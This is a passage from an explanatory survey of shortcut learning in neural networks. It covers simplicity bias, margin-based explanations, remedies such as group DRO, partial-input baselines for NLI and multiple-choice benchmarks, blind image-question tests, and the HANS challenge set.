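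Lovering and colleagues caution that their findings do not establish that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature, since they measured ease rather than changing it. Hermann and colleagues did change it, though in simpler networks and mostly with artificial data. Their experiments and those by Shah and colleagues make a preference for easy features the best-supported explanation, but it explains less fully why the intended feature doesn't catch up later in training.

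### The same preference under reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for its output instead of being shown the right answer. Developers often use it late in training language models. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to repeat Lovering and colleagues' test with GPT-2, a small language model. The model had to continue a film review, and it earned reward for positive text if the prompt contained the intended feature and for negative text otherwise. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" in front of the rating.

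When the training prompts did not separate the two features, the model received higher rewards on prompts where they disagreed if the intended feature was relatively easy to extract. The model again needed more counterexamples when the feature was harder to extract. To get a high reward on prompts with only the shortcut feature, it needed counterexamples in 1% of its training prompts for a task about the words "film" and "movie", 5% for the rating task, and 50% for a task that involved counting spaces.

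The evidence is less consistent for prompts with only the intended feature, which never appeared in training. More counterexamples helped on these prompts in the rating task but not reliably in the other tasks. Cruz and colleagues also excluded runs that failed to produce a good policy, and their models were tiny by current standards.

### Why exceptions may not correct the model

Most real shortcuts have exceptions, such as a cow on sand, and gradient descent gives these exceptions a lot of weight. After 1,000 steps, an example whose shortcut feature points to the wrong label would have a margin of about −7.3 in the two-feature model. Its gradient factor would therefore be close to 1, roughly 2,600 times that of an ordinary example. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) similarly argues that once a model has fully learned the shortcut, ordinary examples contribute so little gradient that the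 exceptions can overcome the preference for simple features, at least in capable models.

This complicates gradient starvation, since confidence in a shortcut weakens the training signal for the intended feature only on examples where the shortcut works. But examples where the shortcut fails do not always lead the model to rely on the intended feature instead. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) identify two reasons in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They studied tasks in which the intended feature is simple and always right, which rules out complexity and inaccuracy as explanations.

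What they call a statistical skew arises because training stops too soon. In the first steps, each example has about the same influence, so the majority sets the direction. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of examples and has scale $B$, the early push on its weight is proportional to

$$pB - (1-p)B = (2p-1)B.$$

This is zero at $p = 0.5$ and $0.9B$ at $p = 0.95$. Further training reduces the shortcut's contribution relative to the intended feature's, but only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving this relative contribution therefore requires roughly squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to about a million.

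To isolate the effect of imbalance, Nagarajan and colleagues gave every picture in a dataset two versions, one with the shortcut feature pointing to the right label and one with it pointing to the wrong label. They duplicated the first kind until it outnumbered the second by 10 to 1. Duplicates add no new pictures to fit, so the same decision boundaries remain possible. Networks trained on the unbalanced data were nevertheless more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, with both handwritten digits and small photographs.

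A geometric skew is a flaw in the solution that training approaches, so longer training would not remove it. When a linear model can classify all the training data correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves it towards the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1. Fitting more examples usually takes larger weights. A model that uses only the intended feature has to fit the whole dataset with it. The model can keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the majority and fitting only the few exceptions by other means.

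Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed to fit everything, in both cases without the shortcut. For a shortcut feature of scale 1, the weight on it satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If the exceptions are so few that $r = 0.04$, the weight on the shortcut is at least 0.6. If $r$ is close to 1, the upper limit on that weight is close to zero, so the model can barely use the shortcut.

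Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that training can favour the shortcut even in a linear model with fewer parameters than examples. Each of their 1,000 training examples had 300 numbers: an intended feature that always matched the label, a shortcut feature of ten times the scale that matched it in 90% of examples, and 298 numbers of random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was about $10^{-9}$, but accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Accuracy was about 90% on the test examples where the shortcut matched the label and 30% on the others.

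The model had memorised the exceptions. Each example's noise is different, so the model could use it to recognise the example, which took smaller weights than relying on the intended feature. Simplicity does not explain this result, because a single threshold is enough for either feature, and neither does lack of time, because training had practically finished. Puli and colleagues also argue that Pezeshki and colleagues' proof does not cover this case, because the data violate one of its assumptions, although the penalty on large scores still works.

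They explain the penalty's success differently. A model that uses only the intended feature gives every example the same margin, whereas one that uses the shortcut gives the majority larger margins than the exceptions. A loss that discourages very large margins therefore favours the intended feature. In their linear task, which has fewer parameters than examples, any model with exactly equal margins must use only the intended feature. Equal margins don't guarantee this in a larger network, which could also use noise to even them out.

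### Theory from 2025 and 2026

In more recent work, researchers disagree about where the preference comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes findings that networks with random, untrained weights already favour simple functions because of the units they are built from, including ReLU. Gradient descent would then start with the preference rather than create it. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that nonlinear units increase the bias.

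*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) presents a model in which computing each training step from the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours intended features. But small batches are standard, and many networks trained with them still learn shortcuts. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent, which uses such batches, on a task where the label depends on whether two inputs agree. Neither input predicts the label on its own, much as neither "wasn't" nor "great" alone predicts the sentiment of a review in a balanced set. In this setting, a shortcut feature that does predict the label on its own competes with the intended feature and eventually suppresses it.

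The amount of data also matters. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The total is the length of the rule plus the cost of correcting its mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while the intended rule takes 2,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut costs about 0.286 bits per example, so for $n$ examples the totals are

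$$100 + 0.286n \quad\text{and}\quad 2{,}000.$$

Training starts to favour the intended rule over the shortcut at about 6,600 examples. If the shortcut made no mistakes in the dataset, training would never favour the intended rule. Kasetty and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which limiting the data keeps a model from learning a complex, unreliable cue.

A feature's accuracy is hard to separate completely from how easily it is learned. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rises when a shortcut becomes more strongly correlated with the label. With several shortcuts, the measure can also miss one that the network learns later.

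### Remedies as tests of the explanations

If these explanations are right, changing the loss, the amount of memorisation or the prominence of the shortcut should change which feature a network uses. Researchers have often tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting birds on to land and water scenes. Its smallest group is waterbirds on land.

Hermann and colleagues varied the prominence of the background in pictures of birds. Networks relied on the background more than its accuracy as a predictor justified. They recognised birds on the wrong background better when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took away the background's colour. This fairly directly supports the idea that availability matters in realistic pictures.

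Sagawa and colleagues changed the objective. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss in whichever group has the highest:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta;\, x_i, y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The method needs a group label for every training example, though not at test time. They combined it with two ways of limiting memorisation, a strong penalty on large weights and stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

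| Training conditions | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained until the loss levels off | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Under the usual settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. A network that has memorised all its training examples has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. Once the network could no longer memorise the exceptions, group DRO made it learn a rule that worked for them. On MultiNLI, group DRO likewise reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% with early stopping, compared with 66.4% without it. Average accuracy usually fell by one to three points. These results fit the accounts of Nagarajan et al. and Puli et al., in which a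 network can rely on a shortcut because it fits the exceptions some other way.

After a short period of ordinary training on Waterbirds, the network classified only 7.1% of the worst group's training pictures correctly, so it must have been relying almost entirely on the background. After full training, it classified 60.0% of new pictures from that group correctly, so it must have learned something about the birds later on. Starvation seems to have delayed and weakened the learning of the intended feature here, but not prevented it.

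### How much do group labels matter?

Group labels are expensive to collect, so some methods try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary network, treats the examples it misclassifies as likely exceptions to the shortcut, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. Correct-n-Contrast also starts from an ordinary network's errors, but trains a second network to represent examples with the same label similarly. These methods still generally use group labels in the validation set, the held-out data that developers use to choose training settings.

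Puli and colleagues compared them with losses that discourage large margins, first with group labels for the validation set and then without any. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over two runs.

| Method | Waterbirds, with validation groups | Waterbirds, no groups | CelebA, with validation groups | CelebA, no groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% |
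| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 71.7% | 75.2% | 53.3% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0% | 60.0% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 70.3% |

Spectral decoupling, the score penalty from Pezeshki and colleagues, did best on Waterbirds without using any group labels. It still fell short of the 86.0% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained with labels for every training picture, although the two studies used different training settings.

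The training settings make a large difference. Ordinary training scored 41.1% on CelebA in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment but 72.8% in Puli and colleagues', which used the validation groups to choose the step size, weight penalty and stopping point. Puli and colleagues found differences of more than 20 points between combinations of settings. They suggest that large steps and strong penalties keep margins from growing, much as their losses do. A new method can therefore look much better than ordinary training just because its developers tuned it more carefully.

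### Is the intended feature missing or only underweighted?

The last layer of a classifier usually computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. A network could misclassify waterbirds on land either because the earlier layers never learned to represent the bird or because the last layer gives the bird too little weight. The two-feature model has the second problem, because the intended feature is fully present but supplies only 4% of the score.

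In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed a method that helps separate these possibilities. Developers train a network in the ordinary way, then freeze its earlier layers and retrain only the last layer on a small dataset in which every group is equally common. The retrained layer can only use what the earlier layers already compute, so if worst-group accuracy rises, the network must have been representing useful information about the intended feature without giving it enough weight. The method needs group labels only for the small balanced set.

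Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it could improve accuracy in the worst-performing group, but the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations. One possible reason is that a feature computed by the earlier layers mixes intended and shortcut information, which new last-layer weights cannot separate.

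Ordinary training is not guaranteed to learn the intended feature well enough for it to be recovered. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* notes that the assumption that it does currently lacks theoretical justification, and analyses a case in which the shortcut suppresses the intended feature. Pre-training may make recovery easier. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained image networks on Waterbirds, and such networks may already be able to represent birds before fine-tuning. Similarly, Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a language model may fail to bring out a feature that is not easy enough to extract after pre-training.

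## Can a model answer correctly when essential input is removed?

The hypothesis-only classifiers that exposed the artefacts in SNLI are an example of a partial-input test. Without an essential part of the input, a model should score little better than chance, so if it scores much better, the dataset permits a shortcut. The test is popular because researchers can run it without first guessing which words or backgrounds the shortcut uses.

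### The procedure

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the usual steps:

1. Choose a part of the input that the task requires, such as the premise, the question or the image.
2. Remove it from every training and test example.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what is left.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test set.

A model's accuracy without the essential input means little unless it is compared both with chance (or the accuracy of always giving the most common label) and with the accuracy of a similar model that gets the full input.

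With large language models, researchers often skip the training and prompt an existing model with the reduced input. This tests what the model can already work out, whereas training tests which patterns a model can learn from the dataset. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options each. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, only the options. It chose the right one 23% of the time when they prompted it and 41% after they fine-tuned it on such inputs. Chance is 10%, so prompting alone would have missed more than half of the above-chance accuracy.

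A third version gives the reduced input to a model trained on full inputs. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, warn that the results are hard to interpret. The model has never seen such inputs, so its answers may not reflect how it normally behaves.

### Ten inference datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the test on ten NLI datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). They modified the NLI model InferSent to read only the hypothesis. The table gives test-set accuracy, except for MultiNLI, where it gives development-set accuracy.

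| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Sentences with one word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| Add-one RTE | Sentences with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
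| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | Sentences with a pronoun replaced | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

On six datasets, the model did better than always guessing the most common label. Its gains were largest on SNLI (about 35 percentage points), SPR (21) and MultiNLI (20). On SPR it also beat the best published result, 80.6%. On the other four datasets, it learned nothing useful and gave the same label every time.

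The model succeeded for different reasons on SNLI and FN+. In SNLI, single words indicated the label, as annotation artefacts would predict. FN+ had few such words, but its automatic replacements sometimes produced nonsense like "That is the way the system creations", and these sentences were usually labelled "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues sampled 50 hypotheses that the model had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed. They found that 88% of the first group were grammatical, compared with 20% of the second.

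SPR is less clearly flawed. Some of its hypotheses state that a participant in an event was sentient, which is true of experts and false of a campaign whatever the premise says. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this kind of knowledge about the world from statistical quirks, but the test score alone cannot show which of the two a model relied on.

### Multiple-choice answers without the question

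This ambiguity is greater with large language models because they know much more. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four of them answer options without the question. The options came from ARC (school science), MMLU (exams in many subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model significantly beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. Llama 2 had the largest margin, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline.

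They then tested three explanations. First, they checked for memorisation by keeping the question but making the options useless: they left them blank, omitted them or replaced all four with the right answer. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could succeed, and the models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin. Next, they had the models judge each option on its own. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they had probably been comparing the options. Finally, they asked each model to write the missing question and then answer it. They examined 43 cases where Llama 2 chose the right option after writing a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these cases, its question had the same meaning as the original.

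Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The models wrote out their reasoning, which often involved recalling facts, ruling out false options or guessing the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then chose correctly, its guess matched the original in 83% of ARC cases, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning as soft evidence, because it may not show how a model reached its answer. Still, it suggests that a good part of this success comes from skills the exams are meant to test.

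Other correct answers do point to a flawed question. In one item, the task was to choose the best demonstration of a reaction that gives off heat from a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

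Such checks are becoming routine. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, flags shortcuts by a majority vote of three language models that answer without the question. But a benchmark repaired by testing prompted models can still contain shortcuts. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected because prompted models did worse on it without the question. When Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the options alone, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original. They suggest removing the options and having a second model compare a free-form answer with a reference answer.

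### Image questions without the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) applied the test to four frontier models of 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They used three medical benchmarks (VQA-RAD for radiology, MicroVQA for microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM for general medicine) and three general ones (MMMU-Pro for academic subjects, and Video-MME and Video-MMMU for video). They asked the questions normally, then removed the pictures and asked again without mentioning that anything was missing.

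Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top. On a separate set of 200 questions sent without images, the models confidently described nonexistent pictures more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, read out a Texas number plate from a picture it had not been given.

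Several things could help a model answer blind, including hints in the question's wording, knowledge of which diseases are common, and test questions that leaked into its training data. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on both benchmarks where the researchers tested this. This is consistent with the model having learned patterns or actual questions from public copies of the benchmarks. The prompts in the main experiment also named the benchmark, so its results include any gain from naming it.

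Asadi and colleagues tested how much a model could learn from text alone by fine-tuning a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On a held-out test, this model outperformed the frontier models and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Leakage is unlikely to explain the result, because the base model came out about nine months before the benchmark. The comparison doesn't measure medical skill, since the radiologists had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions, but it does show that a model can do very well on ReXVQA without access to the X-rays.

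The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and that it should take its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse with this instruction in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. The researchers suggest that a model which acts as though it has an image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. This is only one possible explanation, since the experiment used a single model and the instruction also asked it to give a reason for its choice. Whatever the explanation, benchmark designers who screen questions by telling a model to guess may let through many that it could answer without the image.

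### Correcting for chance

The 70–80% figure is a ratio of two accuracies, blind and with images, and it does not subtract what a model would score by guessing. If $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{full}}$ are the two accuracies and $c$ is chance, the uncorrected and corrected ratios are

$$\frac{a_{\text{blind}}}{a_{\text{full}}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{full}} - c}.$$

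Suppose chance is 20%, blind accuracy is 40% and full accuracy is 50%. The uncorrected ratio is 40/50, or 80%. Subtracting chance from both accuracies gives a corrected ratio of 20/30, or 67%. A model that guessed at random without the image would appear to keep 40% of its accuracy by the uncorrected ratio, but 0% by the corrected one.

GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly without images and 65.5% with them. The first score is 67% of the second. Each question has five options, and correcting both scores for guessing lowers the ratio to 52%. VQA-RAD has yes/no questions, on which random guessing would score 50%. This could partly explain why medical benchmarks seem especially easy to answer without images.

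By the same counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and 77.8% with them. The images therefore added 39.9 points, slightly more than the blind score. This conflicts with the paper's statement that blind accuracy was the larger part of the accuracy with images for every model and benchmark. All these blind scores are still well above chance.

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method that cleans a benchmark by removing every question that any of the models under comparison answered correctly without the image. With three models, this removed about three quarters of MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. Many of those questions may have been sound. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%, of the questions, and B-Clean would remove them.

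The remaining questions are also biased against the models. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the original MicroVQA but 15.4% on the cleaned version, which is below chance. A model that repeats the answer it gave without the image will be wrong, because B-Clean kept only questions for which that answer was wrong. The cleaned scores are therefore useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning, as Asadi and colleagues advise.

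### Auditing a test set before release

Blind prompting does not reveal what a model could learn from a benchmark's own regularities, and many image benchmarks have no training set to learn them from. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, get around this with cross-validation:

1. Remove the images and split the test questions at random into five parts.
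2. Fine-tune a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the parts.
3. Score it on the fifth part, using the probability it gives to the right option or, for numerical questions, how close its answer is.
4. Repeat until each part has been the held-out one, so that every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
5. Average the scores and subtract what the same model scored before fine-tuning.

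The last step separates what the model already knew from what it learned from the test set. The table gives the results.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (objects and depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require vision) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
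| MMMU (academic subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, which left strong patterns in the answers. The answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench is "2". When a CV-Bench question asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions where they are an option, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of its 42.

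MMMU shows why the subtraction is useful. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image, so a blind test alone would make the benchmark look badly flawed. But fine-tuning on MMMU's questions taught Qwen2-7B little, whether the gain was measured by probability or by accuracy (5.4 points), and most of GPT-4o's success probably came from general knowledge. A blind test also gives nearly the same score for MMStar as for the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, but fine-tuning adds 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

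Brown and colleagues then repaired VSI-Bench with filters for each type of question, which removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, mainly those with predictable answers. They tested the result with a video model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 similar questions.

| Version of VSI-Bench | With video | Blind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Repaired | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

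Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 on average, so the improvement came from the choice of questions to remove. Automated pruning gave a difference of 14.1 to 14.7. The repaired benchmark still contains shortcuts, and its mix of questions has changed because the filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues did not rerun the audit on the repaired set. GoldenSwag suggests that they should, because a trained model may find patterns that the filters left or created.

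### Why ignoring the image costs so little

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training gives models little reason to use the image when the question already predicts the answer. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The entropy $H(A \mid Q)$ measures how uncertain the answer is to someone who knows only the question. They compare the lowest average loss that a model can reach using the text alone with the lowest it can reach using both:

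$$L_{\text{text}} - L_{\text{both}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q).$$

If the image adds little information about the answer once the question is known, a model that ignores every image can come close to the minimum loss.

Suppose a benchmark has four equally common answers. In 90% of questions the wording determines the answer, and in the other 10% it leaves two equally likely answers that only the image can decide between. Guessing evenly among the four answers gives an average loss of 2 bits per question. The best text-only model reduces this to 0.1 bits, and the best model that also uses the image reduces it to zero. Learning to use the text therefore accounts for 95% of the possible improvement, with only 5% left to gain from the image.

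The result compares two possible models but does not determine which one training will produce. Using the image still lowers the loss a little. Ahmed and colleagues think that gradient starvation makes training favour text, because the language part of such a model has already been extensively pre-trained. How well the premise holds also varies by subject. In their ten domains, having the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 points.

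They also argue that because training examples always come with the right picture, the loss doesn't constrain what a model does without one. The model may answer as though it had seen the most likely picture for that question. To address this, they add training examples with blank or wrong images, for which the right response is to decline. Together with a first stage that trains the model to match questions with their images, this cut the rate at which models answered as if blank or wrong images were valid from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. However, models also sometimes declined when the image was fine. One model did so in 3.5% to 25% of cases, depending on the training run.

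### A model may not use the shortcut

A high partial-input score shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but a model given the full input may still do the intended task. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* with RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model. Fine-tuned on SNLI, RoBERTa scored 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% from the premise and hypothesis together.

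Researchers picked examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, because these were the most likely to contain artefacts. They then rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed, but left the hypothesis as it was. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. The new premise puts her in the Sahara, which removes the contradiction. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

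Across 300 edited SNLI examples, the full-input model gave the new label about 73% of the time, so it was clearly using the premise. It did much worse on edits from neutral to entailment, one of the six kinds, scoring 42%. Srikanth and Rudinger found similar results with 300 examples from a related task, in which a third sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The title of their paper slightly overstates the finding, since the model sometimes kept its old answer with high confidence.

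Elazar and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion with a test that needs no rewriting. They replaced each premise with one from a random example. The correct label for unrelated sentences is "neutral", so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Across ten datasets and four tasks, the extent to which models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. Giving GPT-3 more examples in its prompt raised its accuracy but made its answers less sensitive to the replaced part.

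The distinction also matters in newer work on AI agents, where a model reads the record of a failed run and names the step that caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that rules based only on a step's position can exploit the labels in such benchmarks. In one benchmark, replaying the runs could confirm a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures. For the others, the label follows a convention, often the point where the agent gave up, so answering "the last step" works well. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful positional baseline doesn't show that models use the cue. It tests for this by moving the cue within the same record, leaving the error in place, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

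### The test can miss a shortcut

A low partial-input score does not clear a dataset, because some shortcuts need both parts of the input. Feng and colleagues built an extreme example by adding a code word to each SNLI premise and another to each hypothesis. The pair of code words determined the label:

| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
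| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so one sentence's code word doesn't reveal the label on its own. A model given both sentences can get a perfect score by learning the nine code-word pairs, without understanding either sentence.

They found a milder version in the real SNLI data. A BERT model scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. One of these examples pairs the noun "camera" with the hypothesis "The young boy is crying". The noun doesn't tell a person whether the boy is crying, but children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras, so the combination points to "contradiction". Researchers who had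 removed the whole premise would have counted this example as hard.

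## What happens when the shortcut cue is changed or contradicted?

Partial-input tests show which shortcuts a dataset contains, but not which ones a trained model uses. To find that out, researchers give the model complete inputs with the suspected cue changed, so that the shortcut and the intended task lead to different answers. The table shows how the three main designs apply to the cow and camel classifier.

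| Design | Test input | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge set | New photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass | Accuracy where the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
| Counterfactual pair | A photograph of a cow on grass, and a copy with sand behind the same cow | Whether changing one feature changes the answer |
| Conflicting cues | A cow's outline filled in with a camel's coat | Which of two cues has more weight |

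The examples in a challenge set may differ from the training data in many ways besides the cue. Counterfactual pairs reduce this problem by comparing each input with an edited copy of itself. In some pairs, including those that Srikanth and Rudinger made, the edit changes the correct label, so a model that relies on a shortcut tends to repeat its original answer. In others, the edit changes only the shortcut feature, so a model that does the intended task should keep its answer. When two cues conflict, the model's answer shows which one influences it more, but the model may still use the other.

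### Word overlap in HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set that targets three shortcuts, all of which lead a model to answer "entailment". The second shortcut is a special case of the first, and the third is a special case of the second.

| Shortcut | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
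|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

These rules work well on MultiNLI. Its training set has 2,158 examples that fit the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that violate it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could keep the overlap rule and handle these examples with a second shortcut based on negation.

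To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of three shortcuts, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. One template has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". They chose words that combine plausibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it described something odd. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and guessing scores 50%.

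Four models were trained on MultiNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, SPINN uses the sentence's grammatical tree, and BERT is extensively pre-trained. The table gives their accuracy.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, shortcut right: overlap / subsequence / constituent | HANS, shortcut wrong: overlap / subsequence / constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% / 100% / 97% | 1% / 2% / 3% |
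| ESIM | 77% | 98% / 100% / 99% | 1% / 2% / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% / 96% / 93% | 2% / 6% / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% / 99% / 98% | 16% / 4% / 16% |

The models answered "entailment" almost every time. BERT did best on the overlap examples. It was right on 39% of those where the premise joined two nouns with "and", but on none where the hypothesis swapped the subject and object.

### Could the sentences just be unfamiliar?

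HANS sentences are stilted, and a model might fail on them because its training data contains few like them. The half of HANS where the shortcuts work controls for this. It uses the same vocabulary and equally artificial templates, yet every model scored at least 93% on it. If unfamiliarity alone explained the failures, accuracy should have been closer to 50% on both halves. McCoy and colleagues also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each grammatical pattern the templates require.

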